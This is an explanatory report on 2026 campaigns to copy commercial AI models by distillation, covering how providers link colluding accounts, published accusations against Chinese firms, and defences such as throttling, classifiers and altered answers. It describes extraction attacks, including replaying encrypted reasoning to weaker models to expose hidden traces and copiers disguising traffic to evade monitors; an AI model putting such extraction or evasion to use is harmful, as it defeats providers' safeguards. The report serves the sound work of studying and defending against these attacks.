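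Khilar tested this on a live system with 742 accounts and on records from Chutes, a public platform that runs AI models. The Chutes records covered three separate hours, with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts in each, and Khilar added simulated groups of accounts to them. The standard measure of such a ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of the group ranks above a randomly chosen outsider. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1. Starting from 20% of a group's accounts, the method reached an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for four common kinds of dispatcher.

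Other dispatchers were harder to detect. Groups that kept using one account until it reached a limit scored between 0.64 and 0.81, and AI agents that used one account per task scored no better than chance. Even when the AUC is high, a fair number of the accounts identified as members can be wrong, because outsiders vastly outnumber members. For one group of 40 accounts in an earlier live run, the AUC over the whole run was 0.97, but a list of 40 suspected members was only 72% correct.

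Searching without any suspects worked much less well. On the Chutes records, the search failed to find the simulated group, except in one partial test on the hour Khilar had used for development. It did find a real group of 46 accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour, almost all to the same model. Random assignment would typically have produced a range of about 60 requests, not eight, so a program was almost certainly assigning requests to the accounts in turn. A later search found another group of 56 accounts. Nobody outside knows who runs either group, and sharing accounts in this way may be legitimate on that platform.

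Timing can show that accounts share machinery, but not why they share it. Khilar included an honest company that spread one queue of work over ten accounts. The detector classified it exactly like a copying campaign with the same kind of dispatcher, and the method found the rest of its accounts from two of them with an AUC of 1.00. If honest groups like this outnumber campaigns ten to one, only about 9% of the alarms from a blind search will point to a campaign. Khilar therefore recommends starting a search only from an alarm about copying. Even then, if an honest company is on the original list, all its other accounts can come under suspicion.

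A copier that knows about the method can make its traffic look like that of independent users. In Khilar's tests, this barely slowed the copier when each account had a generous request limit, but it reduced the copier's speed by 39–45% when limits were tight and the copier could run only a few requests at a time. Strict limits on requests per account may therefore slow down copiers that evade detection, even though the limits don't identify anyone.

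### Testing a suspicion with random slowdowns

A provider doesn't have to rely on watching. It can interfere with a suspected group at random and see whether other accounts react.

Khilar's first paper proposes that the provider flip a coin each week for 12 weeks to decide whether to throttle, or slow, the group of suspect accounts. Each week, the provider also records how much related traffic comes from a second set of accounts. If one operator controls both sets, work may move to the second when the first slows down. If the sets are unrelated, throttling the first should not affect traffic from the second.

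The provider then calculates what the difference would have been under every schedule the coins could have produced. There are 2¹² − 2, or 4,094, excluding the two in which every week is the same. If the accounts are unrelated, the chance that the real schedule gives one of the 40 largest differences is just under 1%. The calculation holds however much honest traffic drifts, and a copier can't corrupt it by growing slowly, because the randomness comes from the provider's coins and not from a model of normal behaviour.

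In simulations, the test detected every campaign that moved work to colluders outside the slowed group. Campaigns that didn't move the work lost 40% of their output. The test can't detect a campaign if the suspect group contains all the colluders, because there are none outside it to take on the work. This happened in the simulations with 10,000 accounts. The test also takes nearly three months, and at the accuracy of Khilar's monitor, the provider would slow between 16 and 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it confirmed.

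The timing study includes a faster and gentler version. For each request, the provider secretly chooses at random, with even odds, whether to delay the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds. If the same worker sends its next request from another account, a delayed answer makes that request late too. In live tests, this linked the two halves of several groups that switched accounts with every request. In each of the first two runs, none of the 50 comparison groups of simulated human users gave a result below the 1% level. Irregular pauses in the customer's software hid the effect.

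Neither experiment solves the problem that honest teams can look like copiers. A team that shares a queue of work will also shift work to its other accounts when some of them slow down. In Khilar's simulations, such a team triggered the throttling test in 82–98% of runs.

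## Which copying campaigns have been documented, and how were they found?

Almost everything the public knows about real copying campaigns comes from the companies whose models were targeted. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that in early 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were already banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was one of the companies OpenAI investigated. Figures for individual campaigns followed a year later.

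### The record from February to September 2026

On 12 February 2026 Google reported that a single campaign had sent its Gemini model over 100,000 prompts. Computer Weekly reports that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee on the same day that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect OpenAI models' outputs automatically and had used third-party routers to get round its restrictions.

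Eleven days later, Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for running copying campaigns. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign, the largest of the three, while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June Anthropic wrote to two senators about a larger campaign. In the letter, it attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba from May to July. If both counts used the same method, at least 122 million of these came after 5 June, and Alibaba's daily traffic more than tripled, from about 640,000 exchanges to about 2.2 million. But Anthropic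 may also have found older traffic that it had missed in June.

The September report accuses seven Chinese companies, whose methods varied. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, then replayed the saved conversations through Claude. Z.ai (Zhipu) used Claude to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. SenseTime bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a relay through a shell company.

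DeepSeek's total was over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days, about 80 times the number Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Lambert judged DeepSeek's copying too small to matter based only on the February number. Using his figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the new total is 121 to 303 billion tokens, although DeepSeek may not have trained on all of them.

The latest of these disclosures is OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing hidden reasoning in readable form. Activity began at a low level on 1 July and jumped on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI then found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000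 users and had fully disrupted the activity by 28 July.

| Provider and date | Accused party | Queries | Accounts | Queries per account | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | Unnamed companies and researchers | Over 100,000 | Not reported | Unknown | Prompts aimed at reasoning in other languages |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 | Network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure; payments and timing for DeepSeek; partners' sightings in some cases |
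| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | 28.8 million in 45 days | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 (26 a day) | Not reported |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 151 million in three months; nearly 3 million on the peak day | Over 3,500 at the peak | About 860 on the peak day | A fixed prompt in each request |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | About 56 (6 a day) | Forwarded customer requests; a shared relay network |
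| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | Not reported | Unknown | Forwarded customer requests; replayed reasoning |
| Anthropic, September | Z.ai | 770,609 in ten days | 273 | About 2,800 (280 a day) | The same cleaning task, rotated through the accounts |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Over 1,500 | About 270 (13 a day) | Replayed conversations from Xiaomi's own models |
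| OpenAI, September | People associated with Moonshot, for a core cluster only | 16,000 in two days | Over 4,000 | About 4 (2 a day) | A shared extraction pattern; none for the link to Moonshot |

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges took place over three months, but the figure of 3,500 accounts is only for the peak, so dividing one by the other would not give the average number of exchanges per account. Alibaba used at least two pools of accounts, one of which had nearly 5,000.

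### From two requests a day to 860

Use per account varied about 400-fold between campaigns. Z.ai's accounts averaged 280 requests a day, if all the cleaning went through the 273 accounts that Anthropic counted. A monitor like PRADA, which starts testing after about 100 queries, could have examined them on the first day, and a modest daily limit would have slowed them. Moonshot's relay accounts averaged six requests a day, and an account at that rate would not have reached 100 queries during the relay's ten-day recorded run.

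Six a day is close to the rate in Khilar's simulations, but Khilar's monitor became unreliable when colluders made up 2.5% of accounts or less. The 5,380 accounts would exceed that share only if the provider searched fewer than about 215,000 accounts in total. Anthropic's whole customer base is too large for that, but it might be able to search a smaller group, such as accounts in Singapore and Japan, where most of the relay's accounts appeared to be.

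These averages can mislead. If each relay account survived for only one day before a ban, it sent 56 requests that day, not six, plus any traffic for the relay's other customers. The February average of 670 also hides large differences. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so those accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 each.

A campaign can stand out even at two requests a day if it asks for something honest customers don't. OpenAI found a campaign by searching for an extraction pattern, a method that works as well on 4,000 accounts as on one. A relay that forwards ordinary coding questions has no such pattern to search for.

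### Linking the accounts

Shared payment details are the simplest way to link accounts. If forty accounts share three payment cards, the provider can sort them into three groups without reading their requests. In February Anthropic found shared payment methods among DeepSeek's accounts, along with identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing. It took these as signs of load balancing, or spreading work across accounts so that none becomes a bottleneck. Alibaba's first pool of accounts was harder to sort because it used virtual cards, disposable email addresses and home internet connections.

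Alibaba's prompts were clearer evidence of copying. It added the same text to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between tags before answering. A provider can search all its accounts for such text. A repeated prompt isn't suspicious by itself, since honest customers share templates too. In February Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain every step of its reasoning. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill, look like an attempt to produce training data.

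A ban can also reveal a link between account pools. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool, the traffic quickly moved to the second. A single ban is weaker evidence of a link than Khilar's randomised throttling test, because unrelated customers may change their behaviour at the same time.

### From a group of accounts to a company

Shared cards and prompts can link accounts to each other but don't identify who runs them. To identify the operators, Anthropic relied heavily on request metadata, the technical information sent with a request, such as its network address and the software that sent it. Anthropic says metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This could be very strong evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published the details that matched. An employee's name on an account also doesn't prove that the employer ordered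 the campaign, so the volume and content of the requests still matter.

Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with MiniMax's public product plans. In some cases, industry partners also corroborated Anthropic's findings because they had seen the same actors on their own platforms. These reports are valuable when a campaign uses several services, because each provider sees only part of it. They are less independent if one company first tells the others whom to look for.

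Relays make attribution harder because several companies can use the same accounts. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore had to attribute requests individually, and mistakes would change the totals for all three companies.

The totals also mix different activities. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure as well as for distillation, and that Z.ai used most of its 3 million exchanges in one ten-day period to clean data it already had. The totals leave out undetected copying. No count of accounts includes the logs SenseTime bought, because the queries in them came from ordinary users of a relay or an app. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, calls such logs a by-product of the resale market.

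### The joint advisory and its dates

The advisory that NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026 names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. StepFun doesn't appear among Anthropic's cases, while Xiaomi and SenseTime don't appear among the agencies' six. The agencies recommend that US companies take three immediate actions:

- detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour
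- subtly alter answers to suspected copiers, so that the data is worth less to them
- share intelligence across model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators

ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that the advisory lists signs of distillation and maps the activity to MITRE's ATLAS.

Some of the agencies' dates can't be right. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before any of the Claude, Gemini or Grok models on the list had been released.

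The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating both models and released V3.2 in late 2025. That would explain how newer American models could have contributed, but the period would still be wrong. The list of models Moonshot used also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without an OpenAI account, so it doesn't belong in a list of restricted capabilities that someone extracted.

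The advisory also says Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that only one distillation case involved models of the Fable or Mythos class. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to distil Fable and gave up, and that Moonshot's relay sent the vast majority of requests to Opus. The agencies may have information that Anthropic left out.

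These errors make the advisory an unreliable source on which American model helped to train which Chinese one, but they don't undermine the claim that large campaigns took place, which Anthropic and OpenAI support with their own figures. The advisory's statement that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns is not a claim that the government directed them. Anthropic told Fox News in February that it had no evidence of direct government coordination.

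### What can outsiders check?

Independent researchers have confirmed that the extraction method worked. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, dated 10 August, describes how they fed encrypted reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models to weaker models from the same companies, which wrote it out in plain text. Tom's Hardware reports that the attacks stopped working after the providers acknowledged the researchers' report. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses. The researchers ran their tests in early July, just as the suspicious activity involving OpenAI's models began, so at least some extraction attempts that month were not meant to copy a model.

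The paper doesn't show who else used the method. Anthropic and OpenAI both connect Moonshot with replaying protected reasoning in a new conversation, which is some corroboration, though neither has released the logs. OpenAI, the more cautious of the two, says it's unclear whether all the operators were one actor and attributes only a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI didn't disclose how often extraction succeeded, which models the operators targeted or how many users had links to Moonshot.

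The claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly served Claude's answers may be the easiest to test independently, because their customers received those answers. Customers who kept the answers could compare the style with known outputs from Claude and from the model they had paid for, as Zhang and colleagues did with relays. A match with Claude would support Anthropic's account of the forwarding, but it wouldn't show that either company trained on the exchanges.

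Anthropic's distillation claims are harder to check than some of its other claims. The same September report lists web domains, a network address and app names for a network of deceptive dating apps, and anyone can look these up. Anthropic gives sample prompts and totals for the distillation cases, but no comparable list. It also doesn't name MiniMax's alleged shell company, so outsiders can't look for it in company records.

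### Few answers and obvious interests

The accused companies have mostly not replied in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't answered Fox News when it reported the February accusations. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that Alibaba had no comment on the June letter, and Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that it did not immediately respond to the September figures. Moonshot's July denial that K3 came from distillation remains the clearest answer from any of them, but it predates the detailed allegations of September. The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations, telling reporters that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar.

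Reporters have criticised the American companies for publishing little evidence. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence or reasoning for attributing the attack to Moonshot. OpenAI told the reporter it was withholding further information "for security reasons". This is plausible, because a copier who learns which detail exposed an account can change it next time. But withholding the evidence also leaves the public unable to tell a careful attribution from a weak one. An independent auditor with access to the logs could check the attribution without publishing those details.

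The disclosures also support policies that the companies want. In February Anthropic argued that Chinese laboratories' progress depended significantly on copied capabilities and so didn't prove that export controls on chips had failed. In its June letter, the company asked for penalties on companies that distil without permission, continued chip controls and clearer antitrust rules so that American laboratories can share more information. The Next Web adds that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and that cheap imitations were a material risk to its business. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that naming the laboratories might prompt "thoughtful government action". He called the copiers' gains "meaningful" and "substantial", although the company couldn't measure them precisely.

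Others accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faces a dozen copyright cases in New York. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their use of other people's material differed from what they accused Chinese companies of doing, and received no reply before publication. Unauthorised distillation is also not limited to Chinese companies. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

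Whether the providers are hypocritical affects how much sympathy they deserve, but not whether the campaigns happened. Their commercial and political interests are a better reason to doubt their claims, particularly those that outsiders can't test, such as how much a rival gained. Their counts of exchanges and accounts are probably more reliable, since they come from the providers' own logs. The claim that a named company was behind those accounts has the weakest support, because the public usually has only the provider's word for it.

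## What can a provider do to suspected copiers, and does it work?

A provider usually has to act on an account before knowing who is behind it. It can start with mild measures and save severe ones for when it has stronger evidence, because asking an innocent customer for a passport does much less harm than closing their account.

| Response | Cost to a copier | Cost to a wrongly suspected customer |
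|---|---|---|
| Extra verification | Another identity for each account | Some privacy and a delay, or lost access if the check fails |
| Throttling | Time, or more accounts | Slow service, which can stop a product working |
| Computational puzzle | Computing time for every answer | A wait before every answer |
| Charge for blocked requests | The price of each failed attempt | A bill for answers that never came |
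| Altered answers | Worse training data, or more queries | Worse answers, often with no warning |
| Ban | The account and its replacement | The service and anything built on it |
| Sharing indicators | Accounts at several providers | Refusals from companies they have never used |

Extra verification mainly raises the price of cheap accounts. OpenAI tightened its sign-up controls after the July campaign against its models, according to The Tribune. But a relay that has recruited people with genuine passports can still pass those controls.

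Throttling can fail to slow a copier whose accounts each send few requests. Suppose a provider limits every suspect account to 50 requests a day. A copier with 20,000 accounts that each sent 500 a day would drop from ten million answers a day to one million. Moonshot's relay accounts averaged about six requests a day, so the cap wouldn't affect them. The travel firm would need 20 days to process one day's reviews. A cap on the combined total of linked accounts would slow both kinds of campaign, but only if the provider had linked the accounts correctly.

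### Puzzles that get harder

Providers can also use proof-of-work puzzles. In the usual design, the customer's computer has to find a number that, when scrambled together with the query by a fixed formula, gives a result whose binary form starts with *k* zeros. No shortcut is known, so finding it takes about 2ᵏ guesses on average, while the provider can check it with one calculation. Twenty zeros take about a million guesses, and each extra zero doubles that number.

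In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic and colleagues (2022) proposed making users solve a computational puzzle before they receive the model's answers. The puzzles get harder as a user draws more information from the model. The researchers measured this information with tools from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much an output reveals about the training data. A copier's queries reveal more than ordinary ones, so copiers get harder puzzles. The defence increased the computing a copier needed by up to 100 times, and at most doubled it for an honest user.

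Those results are for image classifiers, whose answers cost almost nothing to produce. Puzzles add much less to the cost of copying a large language model. Suppose the puzzle for each answer takes ten seconds on one processor core, which rents for an assumed five cents an hour. Ten million answers would add about $1,400 to the $106,250 that the copier in the earlier example paid for short queries. To double that bill, each puzzle would have to take nearly 13 minutes, and no chatbot user would wait that long. A copier can also reset a per-account tally by opening new accounts, a weakness that puzzles share with daily limits.

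### Blocking attempts to extract reasoning

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI put much of their effort into protecting reasoning traces, which are particularly useful for training a student model. One weakness was in how some APIs handle long conversations. As Tom's Hardware explains, the provider encrypts the model's reasoning and hands it to the customer's software, which sends it back with the next request. This means the provider doesn't have to store the reasoning, but it also let copiers try replaying the encrypted block in another conversation, as they did in July.

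OpenAI's latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, tie each block of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. According to OKDiario, if someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed, and older models with weaker protections can no longer read the new models' reasoning. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse extraction attempts while still explaining their answers. Classifiers check inputs and outputs, including anything the model passes to other software. An honest customer who edits an earlier message may lose some useful context, but this seems minor compared with a ban.

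Anthropic announced similar measures on 12 October. It restricts the replay of reasoning across accounts and models, and uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system of this kind for blocking jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety rules. A probe of the model's internal calculations, which takes little compute, screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The whole system adds only about 1% to the compute used.

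If the anti-extraction classifier works the same way, the second stage can also correct the first stage's mistakes. For example, if the first stage flags 2% of innocent requests and the second wrongly confirms 3% of those, the system blocks 0.06% of innocent requests, which would fit Anthropic's reported rate of less than 0.1%.

Blocking alone lets a copier keep trying, so Anthropic also charges for blocked queries. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists this among Anthropic's measures against persistent abusers, along with usage caps and bans. The charge has more effect when the filter blocks more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a copier needs 1/*p* attempts on average to get one trace. At a cent per attempt, a trace costs about two cents when 54% of attempts succeed and $5 when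 0.2% do. If the filter wrongly blocked 0.1% of the travel firm's 1,000 daily requests, the charge would cost the firm about a cent a day, which would probably bother it less than the missing summary.

### What the 99% and the 0.2% measure

Anthropic estimates that its measures reduced the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers by 90–99%, or, as The Straits Times quotes it, to "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The Straits Times and The Tribune also describe this as a fall in the data harvested, which is too broad because copiers harvest final answers as well.

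Final answers and summaries can still teach a student model a lot. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models gained some ability from commercial models' reasoning summaries, even without selection of the best examples. Anthropic's figure also excludes any extraction the company failed to recognise. If copiers moved to another company's models, overall copying would have fallen by less than the estimate suggests.

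The estimate's range is also wide. Alibaba's alleged campaign involved 151 million exchanges in three months. If the estimate applied evenly to that campaign, the remaining extraction would equal 1.5 million to 15 million exchanges. The upper figure is close to the combined total of 16 million exchanges in the three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February.

OpenAI's November figures come from a test using automated attackers that adapted to the system's responses, not from counts of real copying. OKDiario reports that the attackers ran on six models. Attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For attacks on reasoning in the current request, Asianet Newsable reports that the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

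At those rates, 16,000 attempts to recover earlier reasoning, the number OpenAI saw in two days of July, would succeed 8,640 times against the old system and 32 times against the new one. The same number of attempts on current reasoning would still succeed 144 times, so a copier would have good reason to switch to targeting current reasoning.

This is stronger evidence than a test with a fixed list of attacks, but it has gaps. An average can hide one attack that works much better than the rest, and a real copier would use that one repeatedly. The model and the safeguards changed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. People may also find methods in the coming months that the automated attackers didn't. The test doesn't cover ordinary answers, and it provides little evidence about other platforms. In September, OpenAI still had to bring the partner-hosted versions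 of its models up to the same standard, according to Tom's Hardware.

Neither company measured how much worse the copiers' models became. In OpenAI's distillation experiment, once the student model had extra training, hiding the traces no longer helped at smaller inference budgets. A large fall in extraction could therefore mean a much smaller fall in what a rival gains. The measures have also been expensive for Anthropic, which told The Tribune's source that it had turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

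### Should a provider alter its answers?

A copier who is blocked or banned knows to try something else, but one who receives subtly worse answers may waste months training on them. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that NSA, CISA and FBI recommend altering answers. The agencies say providers can give suspected copiers shallower reasoning, vary how they reach correct information, or write in inconsistent styles. Providers can also move suspects to a weaker model or, once they have confirmed malicious copying, alter the answers, in both cases without telling the copier.

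Researchers have tested several defences, which *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) sorts into changing the output, poisoning the data and giving away less information. In most of the experiments, the student model trains on whatever it receives, but a real copier can look at the data first and decide what to use.

Allouah and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the provider and the student. The provider wants to hold back answers that help the student without moving too far from the model's normal behaviour. Its best strategy is to multiply each answer's probability by *e*^(−*λv*), where *v* is how much the answer helps the student, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The student's best reply is to weight each answer it receives by *e*^(*ηv*). The provider acts more strongly as *λ* grows, and the student does so as *η* grows.

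Suppose a model would normally give two answers equally often, one helpful (*v* = 1) and one unhelpful (*v* = 0). If *λ* = 1, the helpful answer's share falls from 50% to about 27%. A student with *η* = 1 counts each helpful answer 2.7 times as heavily as an unhelpful one, which restores the even split. The defence still has some effect, because the student has fewer different helpful answers to learn from, and in practice neither side knows *v* exactly.

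The team tried this against antidistillation sampling, a defence that Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025. As the model writes, the provider uses a small stand-in for the copier's student model to estimate which next words would make a student learn worse, and makes those words more likely. Allouah and colleagues also proposed product of experts, a defence that needs less computation. It blends the model's word probabilities with the stand-in's, which lowers the probability of words that the large model favours much more strongly than the small one does.

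*Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lets the model answer normally and then rewrites its reasoning, leaving the final answer unchanged. A small model reduces the reasoning to an outline of steps, a program merges some of the steps, and the original model writes them up in dense, indirect prose. Both teams used the same original model and the same small student model, and the table gives their results on school maths problems.

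| Test | Original model's accuracy | Student that trains on everything equally | Student that reweights the data | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allouah and colleagues: no defence | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| Li and colleagues: no defence | 91% | 66% | Not in main tests | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 72% | 28% | Not in main tests | Over 2× |
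| Answer-then-Edit | 91% | 19% | Not in main tests | About 2× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's accuracy by 23 percentage points but the adaptive student's by only 5. It also lowered the original model's accuracy by 5 points, raising its error rate from about 13% to 18%, so honest customers lost roughly as much accuracy as the adaptive copier. On harder maths problems, the defence cut the ordinary student's accuracy from 15% to 9%, but the adaptive student still reached 13%. Allouah and colleagues consider these results a lower bound on what a copier could recover, because their adaptive student only reweighted data it already had and sent no new queries.

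Answer-then-Edit looks much better in the table, but it has not yet been challenged in the same way. It also leaves final answers unchanged, which could help a copier who uses reinforcement learning, since correct answers are enough to grade the student's own attempts. If a student gets worse after training on the rewritten reasoning, the copier can notice and stop using the data.

Honest users may want to check a model's reasoning, so accuracy alone doesn't measure the effect on them. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, show cases in which antidistillation sampling produced the right answer but switched language or inserted meaningless fragments in the reasoning. Their alternative trains a small add-on to the model in advance, with a setting for how strongly it alters the output. They report that the answers were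 fluent and that student models trained on them were much weaker, but they designed the method against a copier who trains by ordinary imitation.

Li and colleagues asked another AI model to rate how natural the reasoning looked. The ratings fell by at most 6.2% with their method and by 27–47% with antidistillation sampling. But reasoning that looks natural can still be hard to check, and their method deliberately hides intermediate steps. Someone using a model to learn algebra or audit a calculation could receive a correct answer with an explanation that doesn't help them.

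### A defence that depends on the attacker

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) argues that it makes little sense to call one of these defences effective without describing the attacker. The paper specifies how many queries the attacker can send, how many different questions the attacker has, and what the API allows. An attacker with more queries than questions can ask the same question again.

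One test of antidistillation sampling used 5,231 maths questions. Cleaning up visibly repetitive text recovered much of the student model's lost accuracy without extra queries. With twice as many queries as questions, the student almost fully recovered at the three weakest of the five defence settings. Letting the customer supply the beginning of the answer added about 5 percentage points to the student's accuracy, and with enough queries the student then almost fully recovered at every setting. Some providers offer this feature, but Anthropic has removed it from its recent models.

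Limiting queries to stop a copier from retrying also affects honest customers, who have to retry when the defence gives them wrong answers. Libon and colleagues calculated how many queries an honest user would need to get correct answers and gave the attacker the same number. At the stronger settings, this let the student model recover almost completely. A limit strict enough to stop the copier would therefore leave honest customers with wrong answers too.

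If a copier can get more queries, the defence therefore mainly raises the cost of copying rather than preventing it. Doubling the ten million short queries in the earlier example would add $106,250 at list prices, and less through a discounted relay. That extra cost may still make the defence worthwhile for the provider, particularly if accounts are hard to replace. Libon and colleagues worry mainly that companies and regulators will mistake the defence for real protection and stop looking for something better.

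Most of the experiments alter every answer, whereas the US agencies want providers to alter only those sent to suspected or confirmed copiers. Most honest customers would then notice nothing, so the provider could alter the answers more heavily. But this relies on the provider suspecting the right people. In the earlier example, where a monitor flagged 45 colluding accounts and about 100 innocent ones, more than two thirds of the accounts receiving altered answers would be innocent. A throttled customer can complain, but a customer who doesn't know about the alteration may rely on a bad answer. Giving suspected copiers shallower reasoning or a weaker model seems defensible when the evidence is good. Deliberately wrong content is much harder to justify, even for a confirmed copier, because a relay may be passing the answers to people who aren't involved in the copying.

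Some providers already alter what customers receive. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which showed that Anthropic's API could insert descriptions of invented tools into Claude Code sessions. The API could also replace the reasoning between tool calls with summaries. The published tests of altered answers use small models and mostly maths problems, so they don't show how well these measures work or whether they affect honest programmers.

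### Bans and shared warnings

Providers often ban accounts, but relays replace the ones they lose. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a typical week, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands linked to copying. A rise in bans could mean better detection, more copying or cheaper accounts.

How quickly a provider bans accounts matters more than how many it bans. Anthropic says it often bans accounts within two hours. If the two hours start with an account's first copying request, an account that sends 500 queries a day can send only about 42 before the ban. Ten million queries would then take 240,000 accounts, which would cost $1.2 million at $5 each, compared with $25,000 if each account lasted four days. The copier could send all 500 queries within the two hours and need only 20,000 accounts, but that would be easier to spot. If the two hours start only when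 Anthropic detects the copying, the copier may already have collected most of what they wanted from the account.

Closing accounts one at a time also lets the operator move work to the others. OKDiario reports that when OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts. This should be more disruptive, but the relay's ordinary customers lose their access too, and wrongly linking accounts can shut down an honest company's entire service.

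A copier banned by one provider can switch to another, so providers also share indicators, which are details such as network addresses or repeated prompts that help identify a campaign. OpenAI sends indicators to other model developers. It also shared its findings on the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum and through government channels, and worked with outside services that had carried some of the traffic. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as partners in this effort.

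If a copier uses the same 1,000 payment cards with three providers that share information, one provider's discovery can expose the accounts at all three. To avoid this, the copier needs separate cards for each provider, which could triple what it spends on cards. This benefit is plausible but unmeasured, because none of the companies has published figures on how many campaigns they caught this way. Sharing can also spread one provider's mistake to the others. That risk is smaller if each provider treats a shared card number or prompt as a reason to search its own logs, and bans an account only if it finds evidence of copying there.

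## Do these controls protect the people and works in the training data?

Providers can fight copying by making accounts and answers more expensive, because a copier needs thousands or millions of answers. But someone who wants to know whether a hospital trained its model on one patient's record may need only one answer. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes this attack, called membership inference, as the most general form of data leakage. Attribute inference and data extraction are stronger attacks, which recover part or all of a record.

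### How surprising is the model's answer?

Researchers usually define membership inference as a game. A coin flip decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training data or a new record from the same population. The attacker can query the model, and then has to guess whether the record was in the training data.

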